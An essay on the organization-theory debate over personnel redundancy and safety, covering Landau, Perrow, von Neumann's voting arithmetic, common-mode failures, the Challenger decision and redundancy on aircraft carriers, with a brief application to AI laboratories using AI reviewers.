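# Redundant Staff and Safety: The Dispute in Organization Theory and What It Predicts for AI Laboratories

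## What does it mean for an organization's staff to be redundant?

In engineering and the study of organizations, redundancy means having more people, units or parts able to do or check a task than the task needs when nothing fails. A Boeing 747 has four engines but can fly on one. A hospital may have a nurse recalculate a dose of medicine that a pharmacist has already worked out. When people provide the redundancy, as in the hospital, it is called personnel redundancy. Organizations that run dangerous operations tend to have a good deal of it. Airlines, for example, put two pilots in the cockpit. Since the late 1960s scholars have disagreed about how much it improves safety. Some credit extra people with the very low accident rates of certain hazardous organizations. Others have collected cases in which a backup hid a fault, failed along with the thing it backed up, or encouraged people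 to take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

The word "redundant" can be confusing because it has nearly opposite connotations in industry and engineering. Schnapp (2019), in *pro redundantia*, traces it to the Latin for an excess or overflow, of water or of words, and notes that industry kept the bad connotation, using the word for things that should be trimmed. In British usage, a redundancy is a layoff. Engineers, however, associate redundancy with safety and integrity, as Downer (2009) points out in *When Failure is an Option*.

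Defense planners in the United States have never agreed on whether redundant staff are worth their pay. Donald Rumsfeld, the former defense secretary, held that "a person performing a redundant task is not contributing to our defense", while the military historian Frederick Kagan called redundancy "inherently a virtue in war". Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, quote both men and suspect that the word covers several arrangements. They ask whether the person in charge uses everything the units produce or needs only one of them to succeed. During the Second World War the United States went from five armored divisions to sixteen and used them all, so the added divisions were extra capacity. During the Cold War it needed only one of its three nuclear forces (bombers, submarines and land-based missiles) to succeed, since any of them could have devastated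 the Soviet Union without the others.

By that test, a second pharmacist whom a hospital hires because the queue is long adds capacity. She is a safeguard only on quiet days, when either pharmacist could do all the work alone. Organization theorists call the spare time and staff on those days slack. Some extra units are waste. In the 1950s the US Air Force and the US Army each developed a medium-range missile, and one general thought the two differed about as much as a Ford and a Chevrolet. Blanken and Lepore attribute the duplication to each service's wish to grow.

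### One dose of medicine, four arrangements

Suppose a hospital gives chemotherapy, which can kill a patient if the dose is wrong. A doctor writes the order, a pharmacist works out the dose and fills the syringe, and a nurse gives the injection. The hospital could add people to this process in at least four ways.

A hospital has *duplication* when two pharmacists each work out the dose from the doctor's order, though one would do. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, define duplication as two units performing the same function, and *overlap* as two units with some functions in common. A pharmacist and a nurse have different main jobs, but both can read an order and calculate a dose from a patient's weight, so each can cover only part of the other's work. A third pharmacist who is at home and is called in only if the one on duty falls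 ill is a *standby backup*. A nurse who recalculates the dose before injecting it and compares her answer with the label on the syringe is *cross-checking*.

These arrangements depend on each other. The nurse could not cross-check a calculation that she did not know how to do, so the check depends on the overlap. They also guard against different problems. The pharmacist at home can cover for an absent colleague but can't catch a misplaced decimal point, because nobody telephones for help with an error that nobody has noticed. Rochlin and colleagues make the same distinction on aircraft carriers between checks on decisions and cover for a unit that drops out. *Redundancy as a strategy in disaster response systems* (2017), a study of three large wildfires, identifies almost the same four categories, though it calls overlap "cross-functionality". It adds that each category brings its own risks,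 which managers have to handle separately.

### The arithmetic, and what it assumes

The case for redundancy starts from a very simple calculation. The political scientist Jonathan Bendor, in a passage quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, imagines a car with two brake circuits, either of which can stop it. If each circuit fails one time in ten, and neither affects the other, both fail together one time in a hundred. A third circuit makes it one in a thousand. In general, if each of *n* safeguards fails with probability *p*, and any one of them is enough, then

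probability that all fail = *p*ⁿ

The gain is much larger with more reliable parts. In Downer's example, a component fails once in ten thousand uses, so two fail together once in a hundred million, a rate too low for any laboratory to confirm by testing. Landau, the first defender of redundancy in public administration, observes in a passage reproduced in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) that redundancy need only grow arithmetically for reliability to grow geometrically. Each extra unit costs about the same as the last and divides the risk by the same factor.

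Redundancy protects less when one working unit is not enough. In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann, who was trying to get reliable computation out of unreliable vacuum tubes, proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the majority's answer. If three machines each err one time in ten, the majority will be wrong about one time in 36, which is much better than one machine alone. If one correct machine were enough, the system would fail only one time in a thousand, but under majority rule two errors are enough to make the answer wrong.

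The same people can also work in sequence instead of side by side, with each doing one step of a job. If the job has ten steps, each person gets a step right nine times in ten, and every step must go right, the whole job succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Acquisition Talk contrasts this arrangement, which economists describe with the O-ring theory of production, with Landau's. Adding a second person at every step who can correct the first one's failure raises the figure to about 90 percent, and adding a third raises it to 99. Extra people therefore look most valuable on paper in long processes.

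The O-ring theory is named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The name is slightly misleading, because the joint that leaked had a backup. A second O-ring was meant to hold if the first failed, but the cold on the morning of the launch stiffened both.

The probability of two failures always equals the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second *given that the first has happened*. Squaring the failure rate is therefore valid only if the first failure makes the second no more likely. Engineers call this condition *independence*. A checker who catches nine errors in ten is no use if the errors her colleague makes are exactly the ones she misses.

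Hospitals have long used double checks. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American patient-safety organization, calculates in *Independent Double Checks* that an error rate of one in ten falls to one in 200 if a second person catches 95 percent of the mistakes, the highest rate in the studies it cites. To catch nearly that many, the second person has to work out the dose without knowing the first person's answer. Holding up a syringe and saying "this is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" spoils the check by giving the answer away. In a 2016 survey, only a quarter of practitioners thought independence was essential to a double check, and three-quarters preferred to do the check together.

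Even two people who work strictly separately can make the same error. ISMP distinguishes slips that arise inside one person's head, such as a miscalculation, from errors that the surroundings produce, such as misreading a confusing label. A second person may easily misread the same label, though she will seldom repeat a random slip.

A badly designed label that fools both people is a small *common-mode failure*, in which a single cause disables several supposedly separate safeguards at once. Downer opens with a larger example. In June 1982 a British Airways 747 flew into a cloud of volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines, one after another. The industry had considered losing all four so improbable that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as a faulty instrument. The engines restarted at lower altitude and everyone survived. The common cause can also be human. On one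 Lockheed L-1011 the same maintenance staff serviced all three engines and left the same oil seals off each of them. Airlines that want to fly twin-engined aircraft across wide oceans must now have different people do the same job on each engine, so the extra mechanic protects the engines' independence.

In *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA conference presentation, Jones (2025) estimates that common causes typically account for one failure in ten, and points out that no number of backups can push the risk below the rate of the common cause. Suppose that a common cause disables every safeguard at once in one try out of a hundred, and that in the remaining tries each safeguard fails independently one time in eleven. Each safeguard, taken alone, still fails one time in ten.

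| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of each one's failures have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 55 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 93 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 99 |

The second safeguard still helps a lot, but the fourth adds almost nothing, which fits Jones's remark that going beyond two or three identical units rarely adds much. Jones's figure of one tenth is for hardware, and people who share the same training, shift and labels may well do worse.

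### Why people are not spare parts

Everything so far treats a pharmacist like a brake circuit. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, objects that engineers' backups are usually inanimate and unaware of each other, while people in an organization know that they have backups. A pharmacist who knows that the nurse will recalculate the dose may calculate a little less carefully, which Sagan calls social shirking. If so, *p* is not a fixed property of the pharmacist, because adding the nurse's check changes it.

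Rank and friendship can also weaken double checks. In ISMP's account of failed checks, people defer to a senior colleague, trust a good one too much, or sign off out of habit. Downer notes that watching a stable system for a very rare failure demands an unrealistic tolerance for tedium and gives the watcher little practice in handling one.

Unlike spare engines, people also learn, and this can help or hurt safety. A nurse who catches a confusing label can get it changed, which prevents the error for everybody. But a nurse who has checked a thousand doses and found nothing wrong comes to see checking as pointless.

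The greatest advantage of people as backups is that they can improvise. A NASA engineer of the early spaceflight years described the astronaut as "a redundant component" who could take over from the automatic controls at his own discretion. When an explosion crippled Apollo 13 on its way to the Moon, the crew got home partly by taping together equipment for purposes its designers had never planned. Unlike a backup valve, a backup person can sometimes deal with a failure that nobody had listed, and it is hard to see how one would put a probability on that. Regulators try to assess human reliability, according to Downer, but they struggle to quantify it, and those who calculate the reliability of an aircraft usually treat pilot error and maintenance separately.

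### The parties to the dispute

Martin Landau, a political scientist at the City University of New York, started the argument in 1969 with "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap". Landau used the airliner, "a very redundant system", as a model to defend duplication in government against reformers who saw it only as waste. Charles Perrow, a sociologist, gave the pessimistic reply in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow argued that serious accidents will sometimes happen, whatever the operators do, in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways operators neither expect nor quickly understand. Tight coupling means that steps follow each other too fast or too rigidly for anyone to stop a failure spreading. Perrow held that backups add to the complexity. In the same year, three researchers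 at Berkeley, the political scientist Todd La Porte, the psychologist Karlene Roberts and the physicist Gene Rochlin, began to study organizations that seemed to contradict Perrow's theory. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, their reports of 1987 and 1988 introduced the concept of the high-reliability organization (HRO), one that runs hazardous, complex operations with very few serious failures. Sagan sided with Perrow in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and near-accidents with American nuclear weapons, and warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at nuclear sites could make them less secure.

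None of these writers had artificial intelligence in mind, but laboratories that develop AI now leave much of their programming and experimental work to AI systems. Other AI systems often review the results, and people check some of the work. A laboratory can add AI reviewers almost for free, which makes the multiplication rule very tempting. The European rocket Ariane 5 had two identical guidance computers when it first flew in 1996. The same oversized number shut both down, and the rocket broke up less than a minute after launch. If two copies of one AI model are more like those computers than like a pharmacist and a nurse, a laboratory could have many reviewers but little redundancy. It would need to know this before deciding how many people it can do without.

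## Why did Martin Landau defend duplication and overlap?

Landau's 1969 paper opens with a flight he took on which the pilot announced a mechanical failure soon after takeoff and headed for the nearest airport. The man behind Landau told his companion that his luck had run out. The plane landed safely, and luck had little to do with it. The pilot later told Landau, rather vaguely, that something had been wrong with the rudder and that he had used other features of the aircraft to compensate.

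The pilot does not seem to have had a spare rudder. A rudder swings an aircraft's nose from side to side, and a pilot who loses it can still steer, clumsily, by banking the wings or running the engines harder on one side. This was overlap rather than duplication, because wings and engines have other main jobs. Landau thought redundancy made airliners adaptable as well as reliable, and overlap helps explain why. Engines can make up for several kinds of damage, including some that nobody planned for, while a spare rudder can only replace a rudder.

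Landau thought reformers were trying to remove duplication and overlap from government. They wanted to give each function to one agency, merge whatever overlapped, and run the rest through a single chain of command. In a passage that Acquisition Talk reproduces, Landau describes their ideal organization as one whose units are "wholly compatible, precisely connected, fully determined, and, therefore, perfectly reliable". The "therefore" is weak because connecting the parts precisely makes none of them less likely to fail, and it makes each depend on all the others, so one failure can stop the whole organization.

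Landau was still angry about this two decades later. In *The arrogance of optimism*, Landau and Chisholm (1988) call efficiency the most pernicious doctrine in public administration. One of their examples is Chrysler, which in 1983 copied the Japanese practice of keeping no inventory of parts. About a week after the *New York Times* described the new assembly line, a strike idled 21,000 workers at plants that were not on strike, for lack of parts, and cost the company tens of millions of dollars. The example is weaker than it looks, because Landau and Chisholm never say how much Chrysler saved by not storing parts, and over enough years the savings might have paid for the strike. They concede that there is some best amount to spend on reliability, but they think hardly anyone has ever reached it.

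### Why an organization with no spare parts cannot see its mistakes

Landau's most original claim is that an organization needs duplication to notice failures, apart from any help it gives in surviving them. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, he wrote that if an organization had only the "absolutely minimal number of parts", "error could not be detected".

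If a shopkeeper records each sale only once and writes $19 when he took $91, nothing in the ledger looks wrong. If he also counts the cash at the end of the day, the two totals disagree and he knows there is a mistake, but not whether it is in the ledger or the count. A third record, such as the stock left on the shelves, can often show which is wrong. An efficiency expert would cut the second and third records, because on a day without mistakes they add no information.

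Landau applied the same reasoning to policy. Suppose a city sends all its unemployed to one training program and 60 percent of them find work. Nobody can tell whether the program is any good without knowing how people fared in a different program, or in none. Landau therefore wanted governments that were unsure what would work to run several competing strategies separately and at the same time. He argued that any plan becomes an experiment once someone puts it into effect, and that an experiment needs controls. He called it "the height of folly" to settle on one solution before anyone knows enough to choose.

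Taken literally, the claim is too strong. When a bridge with no spare parts collapses because of a design error, people learn of the error. But a minimal organization has no way to find errors earlier and with less damage, or to learn that an untried plan would work better than one that more or less works.

A second source also doesn't help if the person in charge won't believe it. Landau and Chisholm retell a story from the journalist Tom Wicker about the Vietnam War. The *New York Times* reported that Buddhists had seized the radio station in the city of Hue. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, telephoned the American consul there, who denied it, and that evening Rusk denounced Wicker and the newspaper for lying. Some weeks later the consul admitted to Wicker that the report had been true. He had been able to tell from Rusk's question which answer Rusk wanted. Redundancy could only show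 Rusk that his two sources disagreed, and he trusted the one that depended on him. Franklin Roosevelt, by contrast, deliberately gave his agencies overlapping jurisdictions and checked official reports against unofficial ones. Critics found this messy, but Landau and Chisholm think it protected his administration from deceiving itself.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

People who check others' work also make mistakes, so adding checkers might only move the problem up a level. Landau took his answer from von Neumann's 1956 paper, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. Von Neumann wanted to take the majority answer of several unreliable machines, but the device that counted the votes would be made of the same unreliable tubes.

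Suppose that a voting device takes three inputs, each wrong with probability *η*, and that the device itself errs with probability *ε*. At least two of the three inputs are wrong with probability 3*η*² − 2*η*³. The device usually passes the majority's answer along and occasionally reverses it, so

probability that the output is wrong = *ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)(3*η*² − 2*η*³)

If the inputs are wrong 10 percent of the time and the voting device errs 1 percent of the time, the output is wrong 3.7 percent of the time. Feeding three such outputs, each from its own separate inputs, into another voting device lowers the error to 1.4 percent, and a third round lowers it to about 1.1 percent. So unreliable checkers can correct the errors of unreliable workers, as long as the checkers err less than one time in six. Above that limit, each round adds more noise than it removes, and the output becomes closer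 to random.

The error in this scheme can never fall below 1 percent, because the last device in the chain errs that often and no later device can correct it. Von Neumann avoided this limit by replacing each wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same message, so that the answer never depended on one device. He read the bundle as a "yes" if nearly all its wires carried a "yes". For parts that err one time in 200, he calculated that a bundle of 1,000 wires would be wrong 2.7 percent of the time, and that each additional 1,000 wires would divide the error by about ten.

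This is the result Landau had in mind when he wrote that redundancy grows arithmetically while reliability grows geometrically, and that the costs "may then be quite manageable". They were not very manageable in von Neumann's own example, where running a computer of 2,500 tubes for eight hours between errors would have meant multiplying everything in it about 14,000 times. The comparison is a little unfair to Landau, since a government office performs far fewer operations than a computer and can tolerate more mistakes. But the proof he took from von Neumann shows only that redundancy can make a system of unreliable parts reliable, not how many clerks an office would need.

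Landau also adopted von Neumann's assumption that parts fail independently. This is fairly close to true of vacuum tubes, but it may not be true of officials who trained together, read the same reports and fear the same minister. Landau's insistence on running rival strategies separately suggests that he saw why independence mattered, but the assumption is easy to overlook. Landau and Chisholm quote with approval a supervisor in the nuclear navy who said that the chance of two attentive experts making the same mistake at the same time "approaches zero", which is true only of random slips.

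### The Constitution as a redundant system

Landau considered the American government the best example of redundancy in government. Two chambers pass each law, the president can veto it, Congress can override the veto, and a court can strike the law down. States govern the same people as the federal government and often do the same things. James Madison had defended such arrangements as "auxiliary precautions", needed because nobody could count on officials to be good. Landau thought they served the same purpose as backup circuits in engineering. He returned to the idea in a 1973 article, "Federalism, Redundancy, and System Reliability".

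Landau praised both the separation of powers and federalism as redundancy, but they guard against opposite failures. The House, the Senate and the president can each stop a bill, so the separation of powers is likely to block more bad laws but also more good ones. Federalism gives fifty states and a national government the power to start programs, so if one neglects a problem, another may take it up. But this also raises the chance that at least one of them will do something foolish.

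Independence is doubtful here too. When one party controls both chambers and the presidency, all three may miss the same problems. Safeguards can also err in how often they punish governments for overstepping their powers. Bednar (2012), in *Redundancy*, a chapter on what holds federations together, points out that punishing too seldom invites governments to take advantage, while punishing too often makes the federation's members fed up with the whole system.

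Much of the redundancy in American government also has nothing to do with reliability. In 2011 the federal government had more than a hundred programs for surface transportation and 82 for improving teacher quality. Doran, in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, traces this mainly to congressional committees, whose members want to keep and enlarge their overlapping jurisdictions. Doran thinks Congress ordinarily ends up with redundant programs by accident, without debating whether redundancy is a good idea.

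Overlap that nobody planned can still provide a good backup. Some legal scholars argue that the United States fights poverty more reliably with both food stamps and the earned income tax credit than it would with either alone, because one can fail without the other failing. This is plausible up to a point. The tax credit goes only to people with earnings, so it does little for someone who loses a job and stays out of work, while food stamps can still help. But Congress funds both programs, so they could lose their funding together. Foarta (2022), in *How Organizational Capacity Can Improve Electoral Accountability*, defends overlap on different grounds, with a model in which voters find it easier to hold politicians to account when several agencies of unequal ability work on the same policy.

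However, Landau's arithmetic includes the price of the extra unit but not the time everyone else spends answering to it. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, studied partnerships between government and private contractors in China and found that more bureaucratic redundancy was associated with higher compliance costs.

### Two ways across San Francisco Bay

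Landau had an argument and some good analogies, but no data from real agencies. Jonathan Bendor looked for some in public transport. *Redundancy in Public Transit* (1980), a report that preceded his 1985 book *Parallel Systems*, compared three American regions. Bendor expected rival operators to keep service going when something broke down, and rival planners to search harder for alternatives.

In the San Francisco Bay Area, one agency ran buses and a separate district, BART, ran trains on overlapping routes. Neither was very dependable. The bus agency had two long strikes, and BART had mechanical trouble and labor disputes. Together they were more reliable than either alone, much like a car's two brake circuits. Bendor's explanation was that the two organizations were almost completely independent, so a failure in one did not impair the other.

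The 1989 earthquake was a harsher test because it shook everything at once. It closed the Bay Bridge, but BART's tunnel under the bay survived, and many commuters switched to the train. Access Magazine's *Redundancy* calls this redundancy the most important lesson of the earthquake. The tunnel could take the extra passengers because it had a lot of unused capacity, which would have looked like waste in an ordinary year. But the tunnel also had to survive the shaking that broke the bridge, and a slightly different earthquake might have closed both.

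Washington, D.C. had no such redundancy, since a single agency ran both buses and trains there. Bendor found it more reliable than he had expected, and credited this largely to a conservative technical design. This complicates Landau's argument, because an organization can also become reliable by buying equipment that seldom breaks. The two cities are also hard to compare, since they differed in equipment as well as in the number of agencies. Combining buses and trains in one agency also caused problems in Washington, where managers struggled to run both together and gave the old, ailing bus system too little attention.

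The third region, Minneapolis–St. Paul, had rival planners. In 1972 the Metropolitan Transit Commission proposed a rail system, while the Metropolitan Council, a separate regional body, preferred buses. Legislators could therefore compare two very different plans, the kind of wider search Bendor hoped competition would produce. The argument also went on for years, and the region's first light-rail line opened in 2004.

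Redundancy had different purposes in the Bay Area, where commuters needed a second way to get to work, and in Minnesota, where legislators needed a second opinion. As the title of Allan Lerner's 1986 article puts it, "There is More Than One Way to Be Redundant". A region can benefit from two transit systems for decades, but a second plan is useful only until someone compares it with the first. Doran's proposal for Congress would likewise encourage redundancy while legislators are designing programs and discourage it once agencies are carrying them out.

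### The error of not launching

NASA gave Landau's followers their most important case. Landau and Chisholm contrast the NASA of the 1960s with the later agency. The earlier NASA expected things to go wrong. It developed alternative designs in parallel and tested components independently, and a unit outside the chain of command reviewed all critical decisions, including whether to launch. It still made terrible mistakes, such as those that led to the 1967 fire that killed three Apollo astronauts on the ground, but it admitted them and reorganized.

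While building the space shuttle, NASA was trying to stay within budget, and its officials spoke of "success-oriented management". They dropped parallel development and decided not to build spare parts for the engines. They assembled whole engines before testing the components, so each part that failed endangered an entire engine. They began gluing on heat-resistant tiles before testing them for vibration and temperature, and soon half the crew was applying tiles while the other half was removing them.

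Landau and Chisholm conclude that the turn to efficiency "virtually guaranteed" the loss of Challenger in 1986. That goes too far, since the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. They also consider only one kind of mistake. NASA could fail by launching an unsafe shuttle or by keeping a safe one on the ground. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, rebuilt Landau's theory to include both, using the statistical distinction between type I errors (wrongful action) and type II errors (wrongful delay).

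How extra reviewers affect the two errors depends on the rule for combining their opinions. Suppose each reviewer misses a real danger 10 percent of the time and raises a false alarm about a safe launch 5 percent of the time, and the reviewers judge independently.

| Rule for approving a launch | Dangerous launch goes ahead | Safe launch stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 10% | 5% |
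| Three reviewers, each with a veto | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Three reviewers, majority decides | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Three reviewers, any one can approve | 27.1% | 0.01% |

With vetoes, a dangerous launch goes ahead only if all three reviewers miss the danger, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent, of the time. A safe launch goes ahead only if none of them raises a false alarm, which happens 0.95³, or about 86 percent, of the time. Compared with a single reviewer, the vetoes make a disaster a hundred times less likely but nearly triple the needless delays. Letting any one reviewer approve a launch makes disasters more likely and needless delays rarer. Majority rule reduces both disasters and delays compared with a single reviewer, but it lets through 28 times as many dangerous launches as the vetoes do.

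The best rule depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If one proposed launch in fifty is dangerous, then compared with majority rule, vetoes would cause roughly 250 extra needless delays for each disaster they prevented. Landau and Chisholm cite an estimate that the loss of Challenger cost $3.2 billion. Using that figure, which doesn't count the deaths of the seven people aboard, vetoes would be worth having if a needless delay cost less than about $13 million.

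Independence matters both for catching dangers and for letting safe launches proceed. If all three reviewers rely on the same test data and always reach the same verdict, the rule they follow makes no difference. They will miss 10 percent of dangers and stop 5 percent of safe launches, the same as a single reviewer, but they will cost more to employ.

The two errors also differ in how visible they are to the people who fund the agency, who can see a delay but not the disaster it prevented. Before the Challenger accident, NASA's overseers were worried about delay. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, was investigating why the shuttle was not launching on schedule, and it dropped the investigation the day after Challenger exploded. NASA had meanwhile cut its quality-control staff by 70 percent, according to a headline that Landau and Chisholm collected.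 Heimann's theory can explain this. An agency whose critics complain only about delay will tend to remove the people who cause delays, who are also the people who stop dangerous launches. After the accident the pressure reversed, and the shuttle did not fly again for 32 months.

A formal veto may also be weaker in practice than the one in the table. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, wanted to postpone it because of the cold. A NASA official asked them, "when do you want me to launch, next April?" Their company withdrew the objection, and the NASA administrator who made the final decision never heard of it. Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster* reports that government inquiries still found that the decision had technically followed NASA's protocol. The protocol gave the engineers a chance to object, but the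 schedule made it hard to do so. Adding reviewers can make this worse. Ten independent vetoes, each with the same 5 percent rate of false alarms, would stop 40 percent of safe launches, and managers would soon learn to argue with anyone who said no.

### When the agents choose how hard to work

Landau, Bendor and Heimann mostly treated the reliability of each unit as given, which excluded social shirking. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, dropped that assumption. In his game-theoretic model, a political principal, such as a legislature or a president, decides how many agents should handle a task. The agents have their own policy preferences, which may be opposed to the principal's, and they choose what policy to pursue or how much effort to make.

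In this model, redundancy can help the principal when the agents do not share her aims. An agency that has a task to itself can offer the policy it prefers, or do very little, and the principal has no alternative. A second agency may give her one. The rival planners of Minneapolis–St. Paul roughly fit this case. Each had a favorite technology, and if the legislature had heard from only one planner, that planner would probably have presented its favorite as the only sensible choice.

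Redundancy is less useful if even one agent wants nearly what the principal wants. That agent would have done the work anyway, and other agents may give it a reason to do less. A simple example, which is not Ting's, shows how. Two inspectors each gain 10 points if either finds a fault, and whoever does a thorough search loses 3 points for the effort. An inspector working alone always searches, because she comes out 7 points ahead. With two inspectors, each would rather the other did it. If they can't coordinate and behave alike, each searches 70 percent of the time, the rate at which searching and leaving it to the other are equally attractive. There is then a 9 percent chance that neither searches, so adding the second inspector makes a search less likely.

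Economists call this a collective action problem, and it can make several agents in Ting's model do worse than one. In the example, the second inspector does harm only because the first knows she is there. No reviewer is careless or badly trained, and their failures don't share a cause in the engineer's sense.

A principal may not need a second agent if she can take the job away from the first. The threat of losing its jurisdiction if it works against her aims can discipline an agency much as a rival would, without her having to pay two agencies. Redundancy is therefore most useful to a principal who distrusts all her agents and can't get rid of them.

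## How do aircraft carriers and air traffic control use extra people?

Ting's inspectors exist only in a model, so they can't show whether real people slacken when they know that others are watching the same thing. La Porte, Roberts and Rochlin observed real crews on American aircraft carriers in the 1980s. They found up to a dozen people listening in on one routine adjustment to the landing equipment, and they credited this listening with much of the ships' safety.

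One senior officer compared working on an aircraft carrier to running San Francisco airport with a single short runway that rocks from side to side and is wet with salt water and oil. Planes land and take off at the same time, with live bombs lying around them. Most of the staff are about twenty, and half of them had never seen an airplane up close before they joined.

### Three years of visits

Bourrier (2011) recounts in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* that the researchers picked a few organizations that seemed to be doing far better than Perrow's theory would suggest: the federal air traffic control system, the electricity operations of the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and the carriers Enterprise and Carl Vinson. They later added the utility's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant.

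Three senior researchers followed the two carriers over three years, going to sea for five to ten days at a time. One might work on the deck while another watched the bridge and the third learned in the tower how to launch and land aircraft. They typed up their notes every few hours when the pace allowed. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that questionnaires were of little use because nobody yet knew enough about such places to write good questions.

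Roberts (1990), in *Some Characteristics of One Type of High Reliability Organization*, treated nuclear-powered carriers as organizations that could do great harm to themselves and their surroundings. She counted an organization as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Rochlin later added that such an organization must also deliver what the public expects of it. An airline that cancelled every flight would never crash, but it would not be reliable. He also thought that these organizations could not learn their main task by trial and error, because a single error might leave them no chance to try again.

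Rochlin never liked the name "high-reliability organization", because it implies that an organization has met a standard once and for all. He would have preferred "reliability-seeking".

### Spare aircraft and spare ears

A carrier has spare computers and radar antennas, which Rochlin and colleagues call technical redundancy. It also carries as many aircraft and spare parts as it can, which they call supply redundancy, so that flights can continue when some aircraft break down or the enemy destroys them. The extra aircraft make the ship more dependable in a war but more dangerous to work on, because they crowd the deck. The crew uses a scale model of the deck to plan where to park them. One of the researchers tried this and jammed the model deck so badly that a real crew would have had to push an aircraft overboard.

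Rochlin and colleagues were most interested in what they call decision redundancy, meaning cross-checks on decisions and backup for a unit that drops out. During a landing, almost everyone involved takes part in a continuous conversation on several channels. It sounded at first like meaningless chatter to the visitors. Experienced sailors didn't follow every word, but they knew how a normal landing sounds and reacted almost at once to anything that didn't fit.

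Many of these listeners also have their own work, so much of the ship's checking needs no separate staff. Like the nurse who recalculates a dose, they can check each other's work only because they know something about each other's jobs.

### Four engines and a dozen listeners

The best example is the arresting gear, the equipment that stops a jet when it lands. The pilot lowers a hook and tries to catch one of four steel wires stretched across the deck. Each wire is braked by an engine below deck, which the crew must set for the aircraft's weight. If they set it too high, the wire can tear the hook off, and if they set it too low, the jet can roll off the end of the deck into the sea.

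The crew therefore has to identify each incoming aircraft and set all four engines before it arrives, which means making 600 to 1,000 settings on a busy day. Separate teams in separate compartments set the engines by hand. People in the control tower and at the station of the officer who guides the pilot in repeat the settings aloud, and up to a dozen people may be listening.

The separate compartments keep the teams' errors independent. If one team misreads its dial, only one wire is set wrong, and the jet may well catch another. Rochlin and colleagues point out in a note that all four settings can be wrong together only if the error comes from the tower, for example because someone there has mistaken one type of jet for another. They add that the tower has several further checks of its own. Common-mode failure was still possible, but the Navy knew where it would start and had taken precautions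 there.

In April 1987, while the researchers were aboard, an aircraft made the 250,000th arrested landing on Enterprise. Those landings had required about a million settings, and the ship had no record of a setting error that had caused the loss of an aircraft. This safety record covers only one task, and in 1969 a fire and a series of explosions on the ship had killed 28 people.

Experienced sailors guessed that six or seven serious setting errors had occurred across the whole fleet in twenty years. Rochlin and colleagues used this to estimate a rate of about one error per million settings. At that rate, a ship has a 37 percent chance of making a million settings without a serious error, so Enterprise's clean record does not show that it was better than other carriers. The fleet's rate is more impressive, though it is based on sailors' memories.

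Neither figure shows how much the listeners contributed. The Navy did not record errors that someone corrected in time, so nobody knows how often the teams initially set an engine wrongly.

| If the teams, unchecked, made a serious error | the checks must have caught |
|---|---|
| 1 time in 1,000 | 99.9% of errors |
| 1 time in 10,000 | 99% |
| 1 time in 100,000 | 90% |
| 1 time in 1,000,000 | none |

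If twelve listeners each caught half the errors independently, together they would catch more than 99.9 percent. Alternatively, one very good listener might catch 90 percent alone, and the other eleven might add little because they tend to miss the same errors. The record is consistent with either possibility. It is also consistent with the listeners being no use at all, though anyone who had watched them work would probably doubt that. A log of corrected errors would have settled much of the question.

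### Backups without more sailors

A carrier has a limited number of bunks, so the Navy can't make it safe just by adding crew. Rochlin and colleagues describe two ways the Navy gets backups from the people already on board.

One way to provide redundancy is to run each unit below its capacity, so that if one fails, the others can take over its work. The researchers call this "stressing the survivor", a phrase they take from Lerner. If four equal units share a job and each works at 75 percent of capacity, leaving a quarter as slack, any three of them can do the whole job by working at full capacity. If each normally works at 90 percent, the loss of one leaves the other three with 120 percent of their capacity. They noticed this arrangement on the bridge during a drill in which some of the people there had to pretend to be casualties.

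The other way is to keep a reserve of people who have other jobs but have also learned this one. A reserve needs almost no extra space, but it requires a lot of training, and whoever steps in has to leave their own work. The Navy relies mainly on this method. Most officers and many senior enlisted sailors could do several jobs besides their own in an emergency.

The crew fights battles from the ship's Combat Direction Center, where fairly junior officers make crucial decisions. The center is vulnerable and the ship has no second one, but each of its tasks has a backup somewhere. If the center can't direct the fighter aircraft, for instance, a radar plane or another ship can. This is overlap in Landau's sense, spread over many miles of ocean. Even in calm periods, other people watch the junior officers' work. The researchers remark that staff in an ordinary organization would probably resent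 this, but the sailors took it as help.

Both strategies are vulnerable to a large enough surge of work, which uses up the backups before anything has failed. The surge fills every unit's spare capacity at once and keeps the reserves too busy with their own jobs to replace a colleague.

### Anyone can stop the flying

During flight operations, the researchers saw a much flatter organization than they expected from a carrier's steep formal hierarchy. Even the lowest-ranked sailor on the deck may suspend all flying without asking anyone, and must do so if he sees a danger. His superiors may criticize his judgment later, but they don't punish him for being wrong, and they often congratulate him in public if he was right.

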